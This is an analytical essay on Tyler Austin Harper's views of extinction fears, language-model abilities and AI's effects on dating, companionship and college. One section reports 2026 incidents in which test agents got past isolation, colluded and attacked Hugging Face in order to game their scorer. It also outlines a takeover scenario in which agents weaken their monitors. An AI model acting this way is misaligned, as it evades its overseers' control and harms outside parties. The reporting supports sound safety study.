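# Tyler Austin Harper on AI's present harms and the fear of human extinction

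## Why does Harper doubt predictions that AI will end humanity?

Tyler Austin Harper is a staff writer at The Atlantic and a literary scholar who studies the history of Western fears of human extinction. He earned his doctorate in comparative literature at New York University with a dissertation, finished in 2020, on extinction in British science fiction from 1800 to 1945. That year he became a professor of environmental studies at Bates College in Maine, and in Bates College's *Meet new faculty* (2020) he described himself as an optimist about human survival. He has written for The Atlantic since 2023, according to Briefly's *The Atlantic Hires Jenna Johnson and Dan Zak as Senior Editors*, and later left Bates to join the magazine's staff. He also hosts *Time To Say Goodbye*, a podcast on politics and culture, with the writer Jay Caspian Kang. In 2025 it had episodes on what AI companies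 want and why people are so afraid of robots.

His book *The Paranoid Animal*, under contract with Princeton University Press, covers the same period as the dissertation. According to a Federalist Society biography of him, it argues that Romantic-era writers imagined the end of humanity as a catastrophe nobody could prevent, while writers and scientists after Darwin came to treat it as a risk that people might reduce with technology. Harper thinks this change prefigured today's debates about AI, nuclear war and climate change. He therefore approaches AI as a historian of the fear of extinction, asking who is afraid, why now, and what the fear leads people to do. Those questions can be answered even if nobody knows how dangerous AI is, which is both the strength of his approach and its main limit.

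An existential risk is a threat that could cause human extinction or permanently wreck civilization. AI-safety advocates, also called "doomers" (Jacobin, *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, 2024), work to prevent advanced AI from causing such a catastrophe, including one in which humans lose control of it. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed first, followed by the heads of the leading AI companies.

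AI-ethics critics stress bias, surveillance, labor exploitation, hype and corporate power. In PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, one such critic, Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute, dismissed the statement as "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm". An essay in the magazine Noema argued more mildly that talk of a rogue superintelligence could distract regulators from surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Such damage counts as a present harm, rather than a predicted catastrophe, where AI is already causing it. Boosters, the remaining camp, expect AI to bring great benefits and want companies to build it and people to adopt it fast. Harper's worries about the present often sound like those of the ethics critics, but his doubts about extinction come from the books and speeches of people who expected the end a century ago.

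### Eugenics and the early fear of extinction

Harper's first long essay on the fear of human extinction, *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021), barely discusses AI. It reviews the historian Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk* for the Los Angeles Review of Books. Moynihan presents the discovery that humanity could die out as a triumph of Enlightenment reason. Harper objects that the book, at 424 pages, never uses the word "eugenics", the movement to improve human heredity by controlling who has children.

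He argues that the omission matters because of what happened after 1859. Naturalists had earlier explained extinction by great upheavals that no one could foresee or control. Darwin explained it as an ordinary result of small changes over long periods, and people can plan against a slow danger. Many British intellectuals then concluded that the main threat to humanity was the groups of people they thought were having too many children. The physician Caleb Saleeby announced in 1909 that eugenics would save the world. In 1923 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had rescued civilization from the fertility of "the less desirable members of the population". In 1928 the doctor Charles John Bond compared the poor to cancer cells. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that without eugenics humanity would gradually destroy itself.

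Harper compares these men to the backers of existential-risk research in his own time. Jaan Tallinn, formerly of Skype, co-founded two institutes in the field, and Elon Musk gave millions. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's charity pledged more than $15 million to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom helped found. In Harper's account, a small, privileged group in both periods took it upon itself to secure the future of the species.

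Harper makes clear that he does not consider the researchers villains. He had met Moynihan and found him thoughtful and modest. He describes the field's aims as laudable and rejects as hyperbolic the philosopher Phil Torres's claim that Bostrom's philosophy had the makings of a genocidal catastrophe. But he wants the researchers to face the fact that good intentions did not keep their predecessors Haldane and Huxley from eugenics. Haldane was an anti-imperialist, and Huxley spoke out against the Nazi program.

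This ancestry is a reason to be suspicious about who gets to decide which future is worth saving. Anthony Ludovici, one of the eugenicists Harper quotes, wanted to secure the survival of human life "in a desirable form", and anyone who promises to protect humanity's long-term potential should explain what that potential is and whose it is. The ancestry has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous, just as astronomy's shared history with astrology doesn't make its eclipse predictions wrong.

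### The panic of the 1920s

By early 2024, AI had become central to his argument. In *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule*, Harper (2024) wrote in The New York Times that readers were living through an "extinction panic", his term for a brief, intense period of pessimism about whether humanity will survive. Such panics follow rapid changes in science, technology and geopolitics, and fade as people absorb the changes. The closest precedent he finds is the 1920s, when the public had also just come through a pandemic, a terrible war and a series of startling inventions.

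Harper cites famous people who feared that humanity would destroy itself. In his 1924 essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?", Winston Churchill argued that mankind now had the tools to exterminate itself and wondered whether a bomb the size of an orange might one day destroy a township. The novelist H. G. Wells expected new wars to end in extinction or in a degradation beyond understanding. Haldane wrote in 1925 that if people could use the forces inside the atom, only divine intervention would save them from annihilation.

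The fear of thinking machines dates from the same years. In Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*, artificial workers become aware of their superiority and wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, a biology professor, Makoto Nishimura, took its warning so seriously that he set out to build benevolent robots. Harper sees in these fears an early version of AI engineers' current worries about whether machines will share human values, whether dependence on them will weaken human abilities, and whether they will take over.

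Harper suggests that such episodes can be understood as elite panics, fears that powerful people create and spread because they are anxious about their own position. Those people were eugenicists, politicians and scientists in the 1920s, and are politicians, executives and technologists now. The idea fits Churchill, who was moving from the Liberals toward the Conservatives as he wrote. It fits Haldane and Wells less well, because both were socialists and Harper offers no evidence that a wish to keep their privileges motivated what they wrote about bombs. He does show that the prophets were prominent, but this is a weaker point because the prophecies that survive are those of prominent people.

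The essay puts more emphasis on fatalism. Harper argues that panicked people on both the left and the right believe humans are too selfish and violent to avoid destroying themselves. Anyone who believes this has little reason to work for a treaty or a law, and some reason to look after only themselves and the people close to them. In the essay's opening example, a student at a dinner after a talk on climate justice asks whether she and her friends will need to buy guns, because she expects everyone to be living behind walls soon. If enough people prepare for collapse this way, they help to bring it on. Harper says only that the prophecies of the 1920s might have been partly self-fulfilling. He is right to be cautious, because he does not trace any particular disaster back to despair.

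Harper answers the fatalists by pointing to the poor record of doom forecasts. Some people predicted in the 1920s, and again during the AI hype of the 1960s and the 1980s, that machines would replace human life and labor, but they did not. He also cites the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. Governments signed it less than a year after Churchill wrote that the world had seen only the first chapter of chemical warfare, and in the Second World War no army used chemical weapons on European battlefields. Outside Europe, Italy had gassed Ethiopians in the 1930s and Japan used gas in China, and fear of retaliation probably restrained armies as much as the treaty did. Still, a fatalist of 1924 would have said that no such restraint was possible. The example also complicates Harper's case a little, because governments signed the treaty in the middle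 of the panic, so people can evidently be alarmed and still act.

Harper thinks AI risk is real, though someone who read only the headline could easily conclude otherwise. He writes that today's fears are not baseless just because they echo earlier ones, that Cold War fear of nuclear weapons responded to a real threat, and that today's problems are fundamentally new. He advises people to worry without panicking. He asks for "ambitious, well-resourced government initiatives" and for international cooperation that takes AI and other existential risks seriously, and he complains that societies have left such matters to private companies and billionaires.

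He made the same distinction a month later when he discussed the essay with Sean Illing on the podcast The Gray Area. In Vox's *A brief history of extinction panics* (2024), he went through the most outlandish predictions about AI, then some of the more plausible problems it poses, and compared the moment with earlier panics. Much of his argument depends on whether he has separated the outlandish from the plausible correctly.

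### Does the history support the conclusion?

Harper finds hope in the fact that nearly every generation expected to be the last and yet the species persisted. But any species that can look back on its history has survived, however great the risk it faced. Suppose one civilization runs a 1 percent risk of extinction each century and another runs a 50 percent risk. After five centuries, the first has about a 95 percent chance of still existing and the second about 3 percent. Yet a historian in either one would find an unbroken record of survival. Philosophers disagree about how large a correction this calls for, but it should at least make people cautious about taking reassurance from the record.

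The relevant record is also short. Humans have lived with volcanoes and plagues for a very long time, but with weapons that might end civilization for only about eight decades. A skeptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, takes a position similar to Harper's. It argues that the base rate of human extinction is zero, so any estimate of the risk from technology should start at zero. Even that post concedes that this is only mild comfort. A formula from Laplace shows why. If an event has not happened in *n* trials, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it happens in the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). Eight decades without a nuclear extinction would then imply a one in ten chance of one in the ninth. That number is not credible, because it ignores everything people know about nuclear weapons and deterrence, but it shows how little eight decades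 of survival prove by themselves.

The forecasts of the 1920s, 1960s and 1980s failed because the machines of those decades could do very little. Predictions of powered flight also failed for centuries, until 1903. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Later that year, a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Harper could reply with his view that language models do not think, whatever they produce. But a forecast of danger depends on what a system can do, and we can learn almost nothing about what current machines can do from the failure of earlier forecasts.

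Harper's own examples raise the most awkward objection to his argument. Churchill's prediction of an orange-sized bomb, Haldane's of atomic forces and Wells's of scientific war were good forecasts, made two decades before Hiroshima. Harper acknowledges this, calling one of Wells's predictions uncanny, but he also writes that people do not appear to be very good at foretelling doom. His examples suggest that people predicted the weapons rather well but have so far been wrong about the consequences.

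That gap gives Harper his best reply. The prophets of the 1920s could work out what physics would allow, but they wrongly treated human conduct as equally fixed, as if no government would ever hold back. On this reading, Harper objects to certainty, and his essay does say that the first step is to refuse it. Survivorship and short records do not weaken that objection. A person can think the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1 percent or 40 percent and still agree that the outcome depends on choices no one has made yet.

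I think most readers would accept this reply as sound, but it weakens his case. Once the argument is about certainty, the history no longer shows how likely a catastrophe is, so it gives no reason to rank the danger low. The argument also doesn't apply to many of the people it seems to be aimed at. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked governments to reduce a risk, which is an odd thing for fatalists to do and close to what Harper himself asks for. His two essays even describe Haldane differently. In the 2021 essay, Haldane is too confident that clever people can steer the species to safety, while in the 2024 essay he thinks it is doomed. AI-safety advocates mostly resemble the Haldane of 2021, so Harper's complaint in that essay, about who appointed them, fits them better.

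### The agent incidents of 2026

For a while, events seemed to fit Harper's claim that panics recede. In March 2026, *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, looked back on the alarm of 2023 and observed that people had moved on. They were using AI at work and to plan their children's birthday parties.

Four months later, during an OpenAI cybersecurity test, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked a company that had nothing to do with their assignment. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the records on OpenAI's premises for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. They report that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another,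 and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents' written reasoning showed that they recognized the attack as outside their task. Most seem to have joined to learn how the test was scored so they could trick the scorer.

The investigation covered only about a week of activity and did not examine OpenAI's safeguards. To read the huge number of transcripts, the investigators relied on AI tools that they say are often unreliable. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) added that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were trying to get a passing grade, unlike Čapek's robots, which hate everything human.

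In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) gave a personal view that went well beyond the joint report. She wrote that, compared with the cheating researchers knew of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. The takeover she fears starts with agents that keep a hidden foothold inside an AI company, draw newer and stronger models into it, and weaken the systems meant to catch them, while the company and eventually governments hand over more work. A reader who commented on her post gave a simpler explanation, that a system trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. The two accounts are compatible, because the fears of AI-safety advocates have never depended on machines being malicious, only on their pursuing a goal capably and without much regard for what their makers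 intended.

Part of the old worry is therefore no longer speculative. AI agents have slipped out of their makers' control, cooperated on a large scale without permission and harmed an outside party. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had seen similar escapes in their own tests, and that the UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. Extinction is still a prediction. Several steps that no one has observed separate a hacked platform from the end of humanity, and people can intervene at each of them. But the July attack was both a present harm and evidence about a predicted one, so Harper's two categories are now harder to separate.

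In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely, citing more than two dozen sources. The sources said the models had become difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources are anonymous and describe tests that outsiders cannot inspect, but the companies' replies read more like agreement than denial. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost.

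Powerful people hold these fears, so Harper's idea of an elite panic partly fits. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September told Fortune (2026) that more senior employees were more concerned. The companies have kept building, and The Next Web noted that they were filing to go public as they issued their warnings. But the senior people are also the ones who see the unreleased models. The departing researcher blamed commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors for the decision to keep going, and several of the employees who spoke to Mills thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the danger was. Anxiety about status explains this pattern poorly, because if these employees got their way, their companies would release less or stop training new models, and the employees would be worse off.

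## What does he think AI can do, and does that hold up?

Harper's fullest statement about the technology itself is *What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works*, which The Atlantic published on June 6, 2025. Like his essays on extinction, it goes back to an old fear. On June 13, 1863, the New Zealand newspaper The Press printed a letter by Samuel Butler, signed "Cellarius", that warned of a coming "mechanical kingdom". Butler wrote that machines were gaining ground and that more people every day were spending their lives tending them. He later put thinking machines into his novel *Erewhon*. Butler was more afraid that people would end up serving machines than that machines would kill them, which is closer to what Harper fears from AI than anything in Churchill or Čapek.

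Harper builds the essay around two books. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* investigates OpenAI, and *The AI Con*, by the linguist Emily M. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, attacks the industry's hype. Slashdot's *'AI Is Not Intelligent'* attributed the essay's harshest charge, that the industry's foundation is a "scam", to The Atlantic itself. Briefly's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent* has slightly softer wording, in which Harper writes that both books "suggest" it. He clearly agrees with them, but he adds that calling AI a con does not mean that it is useless or that it won't transform the world, perhaps for the better. He calls it a con because companies sell large language models (AI systems trained on vast amounts of text, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude) as machines that think and will soon feel.

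Harper quotes three executives who, he thinks, make the same conceptual error. Sam Altman of OpenAI boasted that ChatGPT-4.5 makes users feel they are talking to a thoughtful person. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted an AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he wants models that can understand the world. Harper answers that language models "do not, cannot, and will not 'understand' anything at all", and calls them "impressive probability gadgets" that guess which word is likely to come next. But the executives made different claims. Altman described an impression users get, Amodei predicted how well a system would perform, and only Hassabis used the word Harper objects to, "understand".

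Harper takes from Bender and Hanna an explanation of why people believe such claims. Readers are used to finding a person behind every text, so they reflexively imagine a mind behind fluent writing. Harper calls people who don't see through this AI illiterate, and he blames the industry's marketing for their illiteracy. It exposes them to what he considers one of the most concerning near-term threats from AI, "corrosive relationships" with machines that only seem to have ideas or emotions. Some users believe that their chatbot is a divine guide. Others call ChatGPT their therapist and think it better qualified than any human. Mark Zuckerberg, who once promised that Facebook would make friendship flourish, now proposes AI friends for people who have lost their human ones. The robotics professor Tony Prescott defends AI companionship as stimulating and personalized. Harper replies that friendship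 is valuable because it is *not* personalized, since a friend has an inner life that we have to take into account.

The essay ends hopefully, with a survey in which 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to make the country better over the next 20 years. Harper calls the public's suspicion something to build on. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports these figures, from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024 and a separate survey of experts. It also reports that 51 percent of adults, against 15 percent of experts, were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. These results fit Harper's argument awkwardly, because the experts presumably know best how language models work and are more hopeful than the public. Many of them have careers that give them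 a reason to be hopeful, but knowledge of the technology clearly does not produce suspicion by itself.

AI literacy is also harder to acquire than the essay implies. *The Dangers of GenAI and AI illiteracy*, a blog post that praises Harper's argument, describes generative AI as merely a database of everything ever written with some statistics on top. A language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts gradually, and it contains no such database.

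### How a language model learns to answer

Early in 2026 the online magazine The Argument published a reply to Harper in a new column for the worst take of the week. *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* is apparently by the journalist Kelsey Piper, whom one commenter treats as the author. Its main complaint is that Harper describes only the first stage of training.

In that stage, developers train a model on a huge amount of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is 0.69 if *p* is 0.5 and 4.6 if *p* is 0.01. To write, the model computes its probabilities, a program picks one token and adds it to the text,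 and the process repeats with the longer text.

Developers call the result a base model. It is bad at answering questions because it treats a request as more text to continue. The writer at The Argument typed "who was the president in 1880" into GPT-2, a small base model from 2019. In a history book, a phrase like that is often followed by more about the man, so GPT-2 continued the sentence with details about an invented president who resigned under fire and went to Congress in 1887. When the writer added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 produced a paragraph about a Mrs. Taylor who buried an old question among some documents.

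The next stage is instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. A model trained this way will try to write the verse. Claude's attempt correctly named Rutherford B. Hayes, but its lines did not quite scan. The stage after that is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people or programs score them, and training makes the kinds of answers that score well more likely. The writer describes scoring that rewards accuracy, satisfying users and refusing some requests. Developers also use tasks that a computer can check, such as whether a program runs, which helps explain why models are strongest at mathematics and code.

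In the first comment under the article, a reader wrote that Harper is correct because all language models predict the next token at every stage, and later training only shifts the probabilities, while almost all the information is already in the base model. The reader is right about the mechanism. ChatGPT still produces its answers one token at a time from a list of probabilities, so the article's writer goes too far in calling Harper's description false. The writer also gives later training too much credit for the intelligence of current models. GPT-2 is tiny by today's standards, so comparing it with Claude mixes the effect of later training with the effect of size. Much larger base models can answer questions if a user formats the prompt as a list of questions and answers.

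But "guess" means different things at different stages of training. A base model's probabilities estimate how text on the internet would continue. After reinforcement learning, they reflect what earned high scores and no longer estimate any body of text. The writer shows this by asking a model for grammatical English that is as surprising as possible, and the model can produce that too. Even pure prediction can require more than mimicry. Few documents contain the answer to 4,817 × 36, so the best way to predict what comes after the equals sign is to do the multiplication.

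Some critics think that knowing how language models are built settles what they can do. Today in Tabs' *A.I. Isn't People* rejects the common view that the models are black boxes, on the grounds that the programmer Andrej Karpathy has written a working one in 200 lines of Python and that the big companies' models differ only in scale and efficiency. Karpathy's code shows how a model learns and writes, but it doesn't show what a large model's weights have come to compute, which is what researchers mean when they say they don't understand these models.

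### What the models of late 2026 can do

Harper and his critic both treat how a model produces text, what tasks it can do, and whether it understands or feels anything as a single question. A novelist types one letter at a time, but that doesn't show whether the novel will be good. Likewise, finding out what a model can do requires testing it.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to testing whether a model is only mimicking. It puts the model into unfamiliar interactive puzzles without stating the rules or the goal, so the model has to explore, remember and plan. The leading models scored under 1 percent at the launch. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7 percent with the standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it keep notes. Astra scored 99.9 percent with a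 harness from OpenAI, and *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) attributed that result to the software. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100 percent by December, again only with a special setup. The harness matters less for Harper's argument than for comparing models, because even 62.7 percent is far too high for a system that can only repeat what it has read.

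Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of language models, largely accepted this. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he wrote that the system explicitly builds symbolic models of its surroundings, in effect compact notes on which control does what, and he felt vindicated because he had urged this approach for nearly a decade. He questioned how robust the ability is and expected plenty of trouble with open-ended, real-world tasks. Bender, who has conceded less, argues that "AI" is a label for many separate, purpose-built systems, such as those for chess, translation and protein folding, and that lumping them together creates an illusion of flexible learning (Bender, 2026). This description doesn't fit a general-purpose language model that works out the rules of new games, though it was fair to the field for decades.

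Claude could not have copied its proof of the Riemann hypothesis either, because nobody had published one. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, released it on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Skilled forecasters had given only a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another problem of that rank by the end of the year. Alpöge did a good deal of the work. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.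 Willison (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

The proof has no readable version. Alpöge's attempt at one ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*). Mathematicians therefore know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. Harper might reasonably count that as a loss, but it also shows that AI can prove a result without people understanding why it is true.

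Williams raises the possibility that such talent does not extend much beyond mathematics and code, so that a model might prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98 percent right on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already gotten wrong, so the test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use. Still, small error rates add up over long tasks. If a system gets each step right 97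 percent of the time, its errors are independent, and it doesn't correct them, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on something closer to a job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held them to the standard they expect of people. The best two models averaged 65 percent in October. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 17 points above that level, but none of the six models tested met the standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. These results come from one demanding employer judging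 its own kind of work, but they are the best evidence for something like Harper's "mimic and mirror".

### What is left of the essay

Harper's claim that language models are not smart "in any meaningful or recognizably human sense" is wrong if "smart" means able to solve hard problems that nobody has solved before. Amodei's boast, which Harper treated as a confusion about minds, was a forecast about performance, and it has held up well in mathematics. The Argument's writer, by contrast, overstates Claude's abilities by advising readers to expect it to do almost any computer task as a very smart and motivated person would. Unlike Claude, such a person would count the mugs correctly every time and look over a first draft.

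Whether a model understands anything depends partly on what "understand" means. If it means being able to use an idea correctly in a new situation, ARC-AGI-3 is evidence that models have some understanding. If it requires conscious experience, no benchmark can detect it, and none can detect feelings either. A system trained on human writing would talk about its emotions whether or not it had any, so Harper is right that users should not infer a mind from fluent text. But his own claim, "cannot, and will not," is no better supported than that inference. The Argument's writer asks why anyone whose real objection is that AI lacks consciousness would bring up token prediction at all, and Harper has no good answer in the essay.

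Harper's argument about friendship holds up almost entirely, because it depends on what people need from one another. A chatbot that is better at conversation will be easier to mistake for a friend, so his warning about corrosive relationships may even become stronger as the models improve.

Harper's mistake about ability matters most for how he ranks the dangers. If language models were only mimics, employers could not trust them with much, and a model could hardly outmaneuver the people in charge of it. Mass job loss and loss of control would both look remote, and chatbots that fool lonely people would rank near the top. According to The Argument, Harper has kept promoting the essay as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. The essay can't rebut that claim, because an employer needs work that is good enough and cheap enough, whatever produces it. Epoch's results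 are a much better reason to doubt that whole professions will vanish soon, although the next model could change those results. Loss of control, as with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, also depends on ability, whether or not the machine understands or feels anything.

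## What harm does he say AI is already doing to relationships, learning and work?

Most of Harper's complaints about AI's present harms are about lost practice. People keep an ability by using it, so a machine that does something for them can leave them worse at doing it themselves. This is true whether or not the machine thinks or feels. The argument gets stronger as the models improve, because people have little reason to hand a task to a machine that does it badly. Harper has made this argument in detail about dating and college, but has published much less about jobs.

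### Relationships

In May 2024 Whitney Wolfe Herd, the founder of the dating app Bumble, told a technology conference in San Francisco that people might soon have an AI "dating concierge". One user's concierge would talk to other users' concierges across the whole city and come back with three people worth meeting, so the user would not have to talk to 600 people first (Pringle, 2024, *Bumble’s Whitney Wolfe Herd says your dating ‘AI concierge’ will soon date*). It would also act as a coach. A user could tell it about a recent breakup or a fear of commitment, and it would suggest better ways of thinking and of talking to others.

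Harper replied later that month in The Atlantic with *The Big AI Risk Not Enough People Are Seeing*. He borrowed his main idea from Ivan Illich, a priest and social critic who argued in the 1970s that modern professions disable ordinary people. Illich thought that once experts took over tasks such as raising children and tending the sick, laypeople stopped trusting themselves to do them. Harper thinks algorithms now threaten to do the same to more basic abilities, including the ability to get to know another person.

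Wolfe Herd's proposal shows how this could happen. A shy man lets his concierge handle the small talk. Small talk with strangers is often dull and sometimes humiliating, but it would have taught him to notice when someone is bored and to recover when a joke falls flat. With less practice, he finds the next unaided conversation harder and is more tempted to use the concierge again. If many people do the same, he also has fewer people to practice with, and the company that sells the concierge has no reason to stop any of this.

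According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Love in the Time of A.I. Companions* (2026), Amelia Miller, a fellow at the Harvard center, worries about people who take even low-stakes questions to a chatbot. She thinks asking other people for minor advice builds skills that closer relationships need.

A columnist in The Japan Times (2024) was in the audience for Wolfe Herd's remarks and winced with everyone else, but later decided that the idea deserved more thought, given how tired people are of dating apps. This objection has some merit. Before the apps, hardly anyone talked to 600 strangers to find three dates, so a concierge that did the sifting would mostly remove a chore that the apps created. The chore may not be good practice either. Kathryn Coduto, who studies dating apps at Boston University, finds that people can exchange messages for weeks without meeting. If a concierge got the shy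 man to three real dates that he would otherwise have missed, he would get more practice, since Wolfe Herd left the dates themselves to humans.

Harper's argument therefore applies better to software that supplies daters' words than to software that chooses their matches. Daters already use the first kind. Scientific American cites a survey in which the share of singles who use AI to enhance their dating had risen 333 percent in a year. Many app users complain of matches who are engaging in text but boring in person. This fits Harper's account, but it could also mean that AI is improving the messages of people who were always boring in person. Researchers would have to follow the same daters over time to tell these explanations apart, and they haven't yet established whether AI-written messages lead to more dates.

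Bumble's planned matchmaker, Bee, is more modest than the concierge. It would learn a user's values, goals and communication style through private conversations, then recommend matches and tell both people why it paired them. Wolfe Herd at first promised to say "goodbye to the swipe", the student magazine UMSU reported, but by August 2026 she was telling investors that Bee would not replace the swipe and was "simply the intelligence under the hood". Sataua (2026) reports in *Dating apps are swiping left on the features that made them* that the product meant to deliver the new approach won't arrive until early 2027. Bumble's paying users had fallen 16.4 percent in a year, to 3.2 million, and the company was testing a separate app for meeting people at events. Grindr has moved closer to the concierge idea and is testing an agent that talks to other users' agents before the users meet.

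Bumble's retreat is some evidence against Harper's fear that people will let companies take over their social lives, since young daters seem to be resisting. Liesel Sharabi, who directs a relationships and technology lab at Arizona State University, told Sataua that Gen Z wants authenticity most.

AI companions, which are chatbots sold or used as friends, partners or confidants, are a harder case for Harper's critics because they don't lead to a date with anyone. About 4 percent of American adults already use AI for companionship, friendship or romance, according to a podcast from the Ryan Institute at Northwestern University. In his June 2025 essay, Harper objected that friendship requires give and take with another person. In June 2026, in The Atlantic's *There Is Already a Word for the Deep Moral Failures of AI*, he used the word "sin" to describe companies that market digital girlfriends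 to the heartsick.

Columbia Magazine reports that MIT scientists found that people who rely on voice bots for companionship end up lonelier. The best-known trial from MIT, run with OpenAI, supports a weaker claim. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. At the end, people who had spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

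By contrast, De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), found that a session with a companion chatbot relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. The Harvard epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, in *Can We Remain Human in the Age of AI*, accepts that chatbots can bring short-term relief but thinks they weaken people's capacity for relationships, and wants to eliminate them. His view is compatible with the finding, since chatbots could relieve loneliness in the short term and still do harm with regular use. But a month is too short to show whether people lose the capacity for friendship, and neither experiment measured social skill. The results justify concern about heavy users, and Harper's larger claim about lost ability is still a reasonable guess.

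### Learning and attention

In 2024 Harper still hoped that colleges could handle chatbots by trusting their students. For another Atlantic essay, *ChatGPT Doesn't Have to Ruin College*, he visited Haverford College in Pennsylvania, where students run the honor code. He presented a strong code like Haverford's as a defense against AI cheating.

By September 2025 Harper wanted colleges to go much further. *The Question All Colleges Should Ask Themselves About AI* discusses a proposal by Megan Fritts, of the University of Arkansas at Little Rock, to ban AI from humanities classes. Harper calls classroom bans a good start, but he wants every institution to look for the most effective ways to limit and ideally abolish unauthorized AI use, "even if they sound extreme".

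His own answer is for the kind of small, selective, residential college where he used to teach. He thinks such a college should replace Wi-Fi with Ethernet cables, so that it controls where and when students go online. It should ban smartphones and laptops from campus and let students type on digital typewriters that only do word processing. Students would do work that needs the internet in designated labs. According to a professor's hostile blog post, *Are Humanists All Like This* (2025), Harper would also make all students live on campus, give students with disabilities human helpers instead of AI tools, and punish cheating with penalties up to expulsion. The measures depend on one another, because students could get around the loss of Wi-Fi by using their phones' own connections, and around a phone ban by going home every night.

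Such severity comes from a view of what college work is for. Fritts writes that the aim of the humanities is "the formation of human persons". A college assigns an undergraduate essay on *Hamlet* because writing it changes the student, not because anyone needs another one. A student who submits a chatbot's essay gets the grade without that change. Deseret News' *How AI is changing higher education* (2026) lists sustained attention and intellectual struggle among the things that could disappear. The Atlantic's *Universities can abdicate to AI or they can fight* adds that cheating also hurts students who choose not to use AI. Harper had already blamed earlier Silicon Valley products for shrinking attention spans and weakening literacy, which helps explain why his ban covers much more than chatbots.

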